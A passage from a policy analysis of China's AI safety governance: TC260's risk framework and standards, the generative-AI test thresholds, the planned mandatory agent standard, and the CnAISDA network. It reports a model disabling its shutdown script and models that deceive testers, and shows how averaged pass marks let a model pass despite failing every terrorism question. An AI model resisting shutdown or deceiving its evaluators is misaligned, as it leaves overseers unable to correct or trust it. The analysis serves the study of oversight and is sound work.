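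The criticism of closed models is more original. A company with a closed model keeps it on its own computers and designs the safeguards. TC260 objects that the safeguards' rules are opaque, that outsiders can hardly audit them, and that users can't adjust them. The criticism suits Chinese industry, because China's leading developers release many open models while the leading American ones keep theirs closed. The complaint about auditing is fair, and regulators elsewhere share it. But it is odd for a safety document to object that users can't adjust the rules, since a safeguard that any user can adjust won't stop a user who wants to do harm.

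TC260 doesn't exempt open models. In the same paragraph, it says that people can remove or weaken their safeguards and that developers can't update every copy. Chinese state media have been less balanced. Cao stresses that Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's models with help from GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model run on Hugging Face's own hardware. The article also quotes a British academic as saying that OpenAI's warnings about its model's hacking ability served as an advertisement for the model.

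The first (2024) and third (2026) versions of the framework both list foreign export controls as a safety risk. TC260 puts them under supply-chain risks and accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export restrictions to cut off AI supplies. The first version lists chips, software and tools as the threatened supplies, and the third adds services. A sudden loss of software updates could make a system less safe, but the main harm from a chip embargo is slower development. In the first version, TC260 also told Chinese companies to comply with export control requirements when they provide models abroad, so it objects to other countries' restrictions, not to export controls in general.

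The framework counts both American export licensing and a model that deceives its testers as inherent risks, which shows how broad *anquan* is as an official category. A committee under a content regulator, drafting with companies that need foreign chips, would be likely to include such a wide range of concerns, so the range is not evidence that the passages on shutdown or deception are insincere.

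### What readers infer from the framework

Chinese experts who have commented on the framework tend to see its attention to severe risks as a real change in policy. Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered extreme risks one of the most important additions in version 2.0 and wrote that they had become a policy consideration. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new principle on preventing loss of control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). Wang's commentary, which the CAC published on its website, said that the framework guards humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability, which are more traditional concerns for the CAC.

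These readings partly support the capacity view. The descriptions have become more technical each year, and diplomats would have little use for a list of the ways an agent's memory can fail. But the representation view explains some of the text, such as the passage in Version 3.0 that names WAICO as an authoritative platform for cooperation.

The framework calls promoting innovation the first priority and preventing risks both the starting point and the goal, which leaves officials free to stress either. TC260 also doesn't rank the individual risks, so a company with a limited budget could work on hallucination and data leaks, put off tests for deception, and still claim to follow the framework.

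The framework describes the risks in detail, but methods for measuring them are still incomplete. In CNR's report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped draft version 3.0, says China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Hu, writing in Xinhua a month later, says evaluation methods are incomplete for dangerous autonomous abilities, for the development stage and for monitoring after release. Less than a year after CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, Hu wants stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. She also warns against safety requirements that exist only on paper.

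That warning applies to the framework, which has no binding force. In the interview reposted by 华侨网, Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and says companies that follow it may win users' trust. An official of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR that evaluation should combine companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, all of which the framework can recommend but not require.

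## How TC260 standards come to bind developers

Mandatory TC260 standards bind developers by themselves, and other TC260 documents become binding in practice once the CAC uses them to decide whether a service may launch. By December 2026, developers had duties on political content and labelling under these documents, but no duty to test for deception, self-replication or help with weapons.

### From proposal to regulator

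| Step | Recommended standard (GB/T) | Mandatory standard (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A TC260 working group discusses it, and SAC decides whether to add it to the national plan | A government department such as the CAC proposes it, and SAC decides whether to add it to the plan |
| Drafting | A lead institute, often CESI, drafts with companies, universities and other institutes | The organisations named in SAC's plan draft it |
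| Comment | TC260's secretariat publishes a draft and collects comments | TC260 does the same on the department's behalf |
| Approval | SAC and the market regulator issue it | SAC and the market regulator issue it |
| Use | It binds if a rule or regulator relies on it | It binds from the date it takes effect |

Technical documents skip SAC, so TC260 can respond to a new product within weeks, while a national standard usually takes more than a year.

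The CAC has influence at both ends of this process, since one of its deputy directors chairs TC260 and the CAC later decides how strictly to apply the finished standard. Developers have most influence during drafting. The 41 organisations that drafted the national standard on generative AI include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Their engineers know which tests are practical, but these companies also helped to write requirements that they have to meet.

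### How a technical document became an entrance test

Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI rules requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, but the rules don't define what counts as passing. TC260 published criteria in February 2024 in a technical document numbered TC260-003, which SESEC describes as setting a clear standard for the assessment.

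TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) tells providers to assess themselves against the document and submit the report when they file with the regulator. They can also hire an outside assessor. For each provision, the provider records whether the service conforms and attaches evidence. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. According to Ng's *AI Policy in China* (2024), the self-assessments that developers had to complete largely followed this document by October 2024.

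The tests cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as subverting the state, harming the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

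| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions for each checking method | 90% free of the listed risks |
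| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Providers also have to sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", they can't use that source. They should keep a list of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords and update it every week. They have to update the question banks every month.

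Two invented chatbots show how the model tests work:

| Result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) |
| Refusals when it should refuse | 288 of 300 (96%) | 297 of 300 (99%) |
| Refusals when it should answer | 12 of 300 (4%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
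| Outcome | Pass | Fail |

Chatbot B gives fewer bad answers but fails because it refuses 24 legitimate questions, when the limit is 15. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a provider therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects acceptably rather than avoid politics altogether. This gives the state more influence over the answers than a ban would.

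The pass marks are averages across all topics, so a model can pass despite a serious failure in one area. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 badly could still score 97.5 percent. The same might happen on the refusal test. If a bank of 500 questions includes the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96 percent of the sample.

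The CAC decides whether a service can launch, and it doesn't automatically reject one that misses a pass mark set by TC260. The provider may report that the service only partly meets the requirements and describe its plan for meeting the rest, or prove that a different measure works equally well.

### What changed in the national standard

TC260 turned the technical document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The draft went out for comment in May 2024. SAC and the market regulator issued the final text on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, 20 months after TC260 released the technical document. The published standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), states that it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation.

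The national standard ranks above the technical document, but most of the numbers in it have a lower status. The 2024 document made the list of 31 risks a formal part of the requirements and put the pass marks in the main text. The national standard keeps the 90 percent mark for model answers and the 5 percent limit for data sources in its main text, but puts the list of risks, the sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals in appendices marked "for reference". This may make little difference to a company that needs the CAC's approval, since the regulator can still expect it to use those methods. In a note to the English translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

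TC260 also changed the technical requirements. Developers now have to check models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. New rules also cover models that run on users' own devices, such as phones. TC260 dropped a duty to assess whether supplies of chips and software were secure. It also dropped a rule that services built on another company's model must use one that the regulator has on file, though the CAC could still impose that condition.

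TC260 dropped the long-term risks from the May 2024 draft. The final standard also omits them, although SAC issued it seven months after the first version of TC260's framework.

A lack of good tests could explain part of the omission. A standard used for filing needs requirements that a company can show it has met, and in early 2025 there was no agreed pass mark for self-replication. A lack of tests is a weaker explanation for leaving out weapons. A provider could write questions about nerve agents and count the refusals, as it does for questions about subversion, and CAICT had already included dangerous chemicals in its April 2024 tests. Some weapons questions could fall under terrorism or physical harm, but the standard doesn't require providers to ask any weapons questions.

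TC260 translated *anquan* as "security" in its own English title, while CSET's translation of the May 2024 draft, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, mostly uses "safety" in the text. "Content security" would describe most of the tests better than either word alone.

### Why labelling became mandatory first

The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, also began as a low-ranking document, a practice guide that TC260 issued in 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists the guide among the supporting documents for that year's generative AI rules. The mandatory standard took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the CAC's labelling measures. It requires labels that users can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata.

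Unlike GB/T 45654, a mandatory standard binds companies whether or not a regulator has mentioned it in its own rules. China's Standardization Law prohibits them from providing products or services that fail it. They also can't argue that their own method is equally good, which they can do in a TC260-003 assessment.

Labelling AI-generated content was an easy subject for a mandatory standard. An inspector can open a file and check for the label, and adding one costs a developer little. Labels also help the state trace content, which gave the regulator its own reason to want them. Few frontier risks meet these conditions. Competent testers can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and a serious test for dangerous abilities may take weeks.

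### WG9 and its first projects

TC260's AI work used to belong mainly to a group on emerging technologies that also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced a separate group, WG9, to plan and write AI standards. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the laboratory behind China's most detailed public tests of frontier risk. Concordia AI lists four vice-chairs:

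- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the CAC's technical centre
- Wei Kai of CAICT, MIIT's institute
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a security testing body

No company is in the leadership, but many are members. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) counted 89 member organisations in April, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Foreign companies have a reason to join because mandatory standards will affect what they can sell in China. Concordia AI, an organisation outside the state that works on frontier risk, has since become a member.

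In April TC260 named six priorities for its AI standards that year: grading the security of AI applications, assessing how mature companies' security is, companion services, agents, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. The agenda that SESEC published for WG9's first meeting shows how far some of the projects had got:

| Subject of the standard | Stage in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
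| Large models used by government | Proposal |
| Companion services | Proposal for a mandatory standard |
| Detecting AI-generated content | Proposal |
| AI agent applications | Draft of a mandatory standard |
| Services that generate code | Draft |
| Grading the security of AI applications | Draft for comment |
| Maturity of companies' AI security | Draft for comment |
| AI used by or affecting minors | Draft for comment |

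None of these titles mentions weapons, deception or loss of control, despite Zhou's call at the same meeting to anticipate frontier risks. The standard on code generation could cover requests for malware, which would make it relevant to the weaknesses CAICT found in coding models, or it could cover only faulty code.

WG9 is growing quickly. Its second meeting, in May, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, who discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). WG9 must also propose an overall plan for AI standards. By April 2026 TC260 had not updated its January 2025 plan to match the second version of its framework.

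### Two mandatory standards in preparation

The first covers companion services, which offer users continuous emotional interaction with a human-like AI. The CAC published draft rules in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, but WG9's leaders don't expect the matching standard, which will spell out the technical details, to be approved until April 2027. Companies therefore have to follow the rules without it for at least nine months.

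WG9's proposal for companion services had basic and enhanced levels of requirements for data security, content and risk management. The drafters will have to revise it heavily because the final rules differ from the draft rules. According to AI Safety in China, the agencies replaced a duty to have a person take over a conversation when a user seems suicidal with a softer duty to take "necessary intervention measures". They also strengthened protections for minors, including a ban on virtual partners. Both changes concern serious harms that are not frontier risks.

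The second standard covers AI agents. On 27 June 2026 SAC approved it as one of 29 mandatory national standards to be drafted. SAC's approval notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), makes the CAC responsible for the standard and assigns the work to TC260. The state-owned telecoms company China Mobile will draft it with CESI and CNCERT. They have 18 months, so the standard is due around the end of 2027, and they will also produce an English version.

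According to SESEC, the agent standard would apply to agents on phones, computers or the cloud that use tools to carry out tasks for people. Developers would have to identify their agents, limit their permissions, monitor them while they run and keep logs. The standard would also require that a person can intervene in high-risk operations, and that there are ways to block abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down in an emergency.

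Some of those involved object that binding rules would come too early. They argue that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology is immature, and that strict rules could hold back innovation. The point about definitions is strong, because companies can't legally offer a product that a mandatory standard covers unless it complies, so they need to know which products are covered. Too broad a definition could cover simple automation that has existed for years, while too narrow a definition could let developers avoid the standard by redesigning a product slightly.

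The argument that the technology is too immature is weaker, because logs, limited permissions and human approval for dangerous actions are useful whichever model an agent runs on. People are also already using agents. The rapid spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 led MIIT's vulnerability database, CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security to issue separate warnings within about two months. Waiting for the technology to mature would leave users relying on advice that companies can ignore.

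TC260 is filling the gap with non-binding guides. On 1 July 2026 it issued one on deploying and using agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Four weeks later it published a draft on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and gave the public two weeks to comment. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) notes that the draft covers identity checks and access control. Such guides let TC260 test requirements before they become law, which partly addresses the worry about acting too early.

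A harder problem for the drafters is deciding what an "emergency shutdown" has to withstand. TC260's own framework describes a model that disabled its shutdown script. If the standard requires only a working stop button, developers could pass by testing it on an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. Requiring a stop mechanism that the agent can't reach or change would make the standard a real safeguard against loss of control.

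### Which frontier risks have reached a binding text

As of December 2026, no frontier risk has its own required test in a mandatory TC260 standard or in the standard that supports CAC filing. The legal position differs by risk:

| Risk | Strongest TC260 text that deals with it | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | A non-binding guide to AI emergencies, which lists a model sharing hacking techniques as an incident | No required test of what a model can do |
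| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | The non-binding framework | No required test |
| Deception of testers and self-replication | The non-binding framework | No required test |
| Agents acting outside human direction | The mandatory agent standard, still in preparation | Nothing under that standard until it takes effect |
| Hidden backdoors in a model | GB/T 45654, a recommended standard | Check regularly, if the CAC relies on this part of the standard |

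Higher-ranking laws have not filled these gaps. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but AI Safety in China found that it creates no new duties for developers. The next batch of mandatory standards projects didn't fill the gaps either. In July 2026 SAC approved two more for TC260 to draft under the CAC, one on classifying online abuse and one on the security of smart toys (Standardization Administration of China, *国家标准委关于下达2026年第七批强制性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026).

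So far the control view has best predicted the binding texts. The duties in force mostly concern content and traceability, and the more ambitious language remains in non-binding documents. The agent standard is the best evidence for the capacity view, because it would turn a subject from TC260's framework into legal requirements for engineers.

On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This could matter a great deal for frontier risk. The CAC reviews a service before it reaches the public, but a dangerous model can cause harm earlier, while its developer is still testing it. Life-cycle standards could cover that period. However, TC260 has used similar language before without setting duties for testing, and the NDRC doesn't run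 the standards system. The promise will mean more when SAC approves specific projects to carry it out.

An updated standards plan that included tests for dangerous capabilities would be an early sign of progress, and a mandatory standards project would be a stronger one. Requiring developers to "pay attention" to biological weapons would add little. A separate question bank with its own pass mark would do more, because a model could no longer make up for dangerous answers with good answers to political questions. To cover loss of control, the standard would need to test what a model does when it has tools and a reason to avoid shutdown.

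The CAC could act sooner than any of this. Ng pointed out in 2024 that it could add questions about biological weapons to the self-assessments developers already submit. If the CAC held back a model for failing such a test, that would be the clearest evidence of a binding duty.

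## Why China's safety institute is a network

No Chinese standard yet requires testing for frontier risk, so testing depends on institutions that choose to do it. In the UK and the US, government safety institutes do much of this work. CnAISDA calls itself China's equivalent but has carried out no known tests since its launch in February 2025. It represents eight institutions, some of which test models, and arranges meetings between them and foreign experts.

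### From Bletchley to Paris

The UK hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics, and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK and the US announced their safety institutes there, and Singer and colleagues think this motivated a small group of well-connected Chinese experts to create a counterpart.

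The idea of a Chinese safety institute surfaced publicly in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists welcomed it in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor. The following month, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and rumours spread that an institute was coming. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai made competing bids for the role. A Shanghai group launched in July and Beijing-AISI in September. Websites claiming to represent a national institute also appeared. DigiChina found a site from September 2024 that used the Chinese name CnAISDA later adopted but listed no people or organisations.

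Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was involved in several of these efforts. He had served on the UN's advisory body on AI and warned the Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In a speech at the UN that September, he showed a slide on a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly similar to a safety institute. He also directs Beijing-AISI, which does some of the work of a national safety institute at the city level.

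Beijing-AISI appears to evaluate Chinese models for safety. Its projects include ForesightSafety Bench, a benchmark that Triolo, Graylin and colleagues link to research on autonomous agents, AI in science, AI in robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. This work is closer to the original purpose of the British and American institutes than most of CAICT's testing. But neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group was among CnAISDA's members when it launched. CnAISDA's website does feature Zeng as an expert, and his academy's Institute of Automation is a member.

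Foreign events made the matter more urgent. In November 2024 the US convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina lists several possible reasons: China's bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute that nobody then invited. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as an attempt to standardise model testing among Western countries and exclude China.

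CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that more than 60 AI specialists took part and over 140,000 people watched online. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, said CnAISDA would represent "the Chinese side" in dealings with safety institutes and help carry out China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. A vice premier was in Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but Geopolitechs found the official delegation low-key. Academics and institute staff presented the new body.

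The eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and CCID

Tsinghua is the hub, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. Among the members, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run tests. IAPS, an American think tank, judged in its overview *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that BAAI's most significant contribution to safety was probably its work on international cooperation.

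### What the founding statement proposes

At the launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals:

1. A global governance system with the UN at its centre, in which safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice.
2. Cooperation against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Scientific agreement on red lines, and early warning of systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm.
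4. More sharing of information about safety standards, regulation and research.
5. An international network for safety research, with expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Help for developing countries, including shared platforms for safety testing.

The first proposal gives safety institutes a role alongside the UN, which Singer and colleagues find significant because Beijing traditionally prefers to handle such issues inside the UN. It is also the most demanding of the six. Under it, the international community should know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous ones. Someone would need the power to inspect models and stop their release, but CnAISDA doesn't ask for that power or suggest who should have it.

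The Chinese and English texts differ on the third proposal. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese mentions only early warning (进行预警). A tester can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to do with its yellow lines. A general call for warnings is much easier to satisfy. Neither version commits CnAISDA or its members to testing a model, publishing a result or meeting a deadline.

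### Why "network", and why "development" comes first

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association", drops "research" and puts "safety" before "development".

"Network" describes the organisation accurately. Singer and colleagues suggest that the translators may have chosen "association" in English to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding statement was adapted to match, so its English text lists "associations" where the Chinese lists "safety research networks" next to safety institutes as one kind of body that countries have set up.

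The Chinese name puts development first because balancing development and security is one of Xi's core messages, and a body that dealt only with *anquan* would have sounded incomplete to officials. Singer and colleagues think the English order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners. This is plausible, but CnAISDA's organisers don't use that order consistently. I-AIIG's English report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph, and I-AIIG (2026) used "Development & Safety" again a year later. Some of the difference may be careless translation.

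### How CnAISDA compares with other institutes

The UK and the US created new bodies inside government. By the time of the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had launched institutes, and Canada, France and India had chosen a cheaper design, dividing the work among existing organisations. China also used this structure, but kept the UK and US institutes' focus on risks from advanced AI. CnAISDA's founding statement mentions existential risk, whereas France and India did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI when they announced their institutes in January 2025.

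Singer and colleagues give staff and budget figures only for the UK institute, and these date from June 2025.

| | UK | US | Canada, France and India | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Government body | Government body | Groups of existing organisations with a shared mandate | Network of eight institutions; no clear sign that it is a government office |
| Staff | Over 100 full-time | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No dedicated staff known |
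| Budget | £50 million a year | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | None known |
| Access to models | Companies cooperate | Companies cooperate voluntarily | Depends on the organisation | None of its own |
| Own testing | Yes | Yes | Left to the participating organisations | No; some members test models |
| Ability to speak for the government | Yes, on AI safety | Partly; the Treasury leads talks with China | Canada and France belong to the international network | Says it represents China to other institutes; cannot visibly commit ministries |

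The main difference between CnAISDA and the British and American institutes is that CnAISDA has no testers of its own. However, a body doesn't have to test models to be accepted as a safety institute. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that the EU AI Office is mainly a regulator and does almost no research, yet has served as a safety institute in practice. The EU was one of the ten initial members of the international network of safety institutes. Unlike the AI Office, CnAISDA has no legal powers, and it also has no laboratory.

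### The case for a network

The best argument for a network is that China's existing institutions already had the expertise. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had testers, and Tsinghua had people who knew both foreign researchers and Chinese officials. A new institute would have had to hire many of these people away from their employers.

The network also gives its experts more than one route to influence. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's website lists Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT among its leaders. They also help lead WG9, so they could pass ideas from CnAISDA meetings to people who draft requirements for developers.

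Critics can reply that CnAISDA doesn't control any of this expertise. Its members do other work, some of which conflicts with independent testing. Triolo notes that the Shanghai laboratory develops its own models, does commercial work and receives government support, and may also evaluate competitors. He thinks China still has to combine the strengths of Shanghai and Beijing into a national evaluator that others trust to be independent. A separate institute with no models to promote would have had an advantage in earning that trust.

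A second argument is that a network was quick to set up. China could announce one in time for the Paris summit without hiring staff, finding a building or passing a law. But the announcement still came 15 months after the UK and the US had announced their institutes, and Chinese institutions spent part of that time competing over who would lead.

The third argument is that a network let China avoid choosing a single institution. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory have different sponsors, and choosing one would have strengthened its sponsor and weakened the others. Singer and colleagues add that the arrangement lets the Party decide later who should regulate frontier AI.

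Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs interpreted the same facts less favourably, suggesting that Chinese institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety and that the government either hadn't decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. The membership supports this reading, since none of the eight founders answers to the CAC, which controls releases, and CNCERT is not a member. If the government had wanted CnAISDA to affect releases, it would probably have included such institutions.

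### The case against it

CnAISDA's most obvious weakness is its lack of resources. In late 2025, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. An English-only website suits an organisation that mainly talks to foreigners better than one that wants to change how Chinese companies behave.

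Defenders can point out that CnAISDA's members have staff and money, so it needs little of its own. Singer and colleagues think even a body that adds no new capacity can help by giving foreign institutes one clear point of contact. This argument works well for meetings, but a joint test is harder to run without resources, because somebody has to choose the models, pay for the computing and decide what to publish when two laboratories get different results.

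The second objection is that CnAISDA has no right to examine models before their release. But the British and American institutes relied on the companies' cooperation when they jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Asia Society notes that the US evaluation process created by an executive order in June 2026 is still voluntary. CnAISDA could ask for the same cooperation, and CAICT has already shown through AIIA's safety commitments that it can get Chinese companies to sign up to joint projects.

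Many leading Chinese models are also open, so any member with enough computing power can test them after release. In her article on the launch, Fu Ying argued that this transparency makes problems easier to detect, though she accepted that open models may be easier to misuse. But finding a problem after release has limited use if people have already downloaded the model. Closed models and models still in development are harder to test, and CnAISDA has no known agreement with any company that would give it access to them.

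The third problem is CnAISDA's authority, though an official has now backed its claim to government support. At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre for innovation at NDRC, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement makes NDRC a more likely sponsor, but it doesn't show that NDRC supervises CnAISDA or that CnAISDA can make promises on NDRC's behalf.

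Recent diplomacy suggests that ministries have kept that power. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side in the 2024 China-US talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In May 2026, the two presidents agreed on a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China wanted these new talks to be technical, but in July it was still deciding which ministry officials to send (Quartz, 2026).

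Responsibility for frontier AI is divided in Washington too. Asia Society lists nine American agencies and offices with something to contribute, and finds that none clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other countries about reducing risk. So a single institute wouldn't automatically make authority clear. American negotiators can at least bring results from a government body that tests models, while Chinese negotiators would have to get theirs from CnAISDA's members or from another institute.

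### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

CnAISDA's first major public activity after the launch was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at WAIC 2025. It was the conference's first main forum or plenary to focus explicitly on AI safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened the session, and the speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of CAICT and CCID. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAICT also released its updated safety commitments there.

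CnAISDA also hosted panels with foreign experts on technical verification, meaning ways to check that another country or company is keeping to an agreement, and on risks from AI agents. AI Frontiers suggests that many people in the audience were hearing about these subjects for the first time. If so, the panels helped introduce the subjects in China, even though CnAISDA exists mainly to deal with foreigners.

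CnAISDA's activity between conferences is less visible. In March 2026, experts from CnAISDA and CAICT joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which works on international AI safety cooperation. The Safe AI Forum presented research on how countries might design agreements on extreme AI risks and verify compliance. I-AIIG, which hosted the meeting, didn't name the CnAISDA experts or describe anything they presented.

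The July 2026 workshop at WAIC was more technical. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), it drew more than 70 people, including conference delegates from the UK, the US, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao named three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that countries could build trust through open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

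The presentations covered four pieces of work:

| Speaker | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | New safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | Assessing countries' AI capabilities |
| Xu Wei | Tsinghua | Safety benchmarking |
| Xu Jia | Shanghai AI Laboratory | A "maturity model" for AI safety capability |

This was a clear move towards methods that engineers could compare, whereas several speakers at the Paris launch had discussed legislation, uses of AI and broad principles. The maturity model might also matter inside China because TC260 is drafting a standard on the maturity of companies' AI security, although I-AIIG doesn't connect the two.

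But every speaker came from a member institution, and three of the four were from Tsinghua. I-AIIG reported no joint test, agreed method or new commitment. The participants discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have, so this was still unsettled 17 months after the launch. I-AIIG said that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but the research it described was the members' own work.

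On this record, CnAISDA represents safety work and helps people talk about it. Geopolitechs predicted in early 2025 that this would be its main function and that it was unlikely to evaluate models in the short term. Both predictions have held up so far.

### What would mark a change

The easiest change would be a joint test. CnAISDA could first ask CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to test the same model for the same risk. It could then publish both results and explain any differences. This would need no new law and would show whether the network can coordinate its members. A test with a foreign institute would be more significant because each side would have to accept the other's methods.

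Even a small budget could pay for a secretariat that works between conferences, and publishing the budget's source would show which part of the state CnAISDA answers to. Money from NDRC would suggest that the government sees frontier safety as part of economic planning. Money from CAC would bring CnAISDA closer to the agency that approves services, and possibly to that agency's concern with political content.

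A mandate to test models before release would matter most. On 29 June 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for better systems of AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) reads this as a sign that Beijing is preparing to control model releases more closely. If it does, the CAC, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be more obvious choices than CnAISDA to run the tests, because all three have more experience of reviewing or testing models. The State Council could give one of them the job and leave CnAISDA to explain the results abroad.

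## How ministry ties affect research, publication and influence

If the State Council chooses one institution to test models before release, it will also decide which part of the state has the most influence over the tester. A ministry can influence an institute by choosing its leaders, paying for its projects, sending it customers, controlling what it publishes and giving it access to senior officials. Public evidence suggests these ties affect what institutes study and who listens to them. There is much weaker evidence that ministries change the institutes' findings.

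### Leadership posts

TC260 is the clearest case of influence through appointments, since its chair is also a deputy director of the CAC. Four state bodies supply the vice-chairs of WG9, so each can object to a draft long before the public sees it. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, comes from a laboratory funded by a city government, which may have made him easier for competing ministries to accept.

*新基建产品手册* (2020), a CAICT product manual, describes CAICT as a research institution directly under MIIT. That status clearly gives the ministry power over senior posts, but less is public about how it uses that power. No ministry is known to have removed an institute's head over a safety finding.

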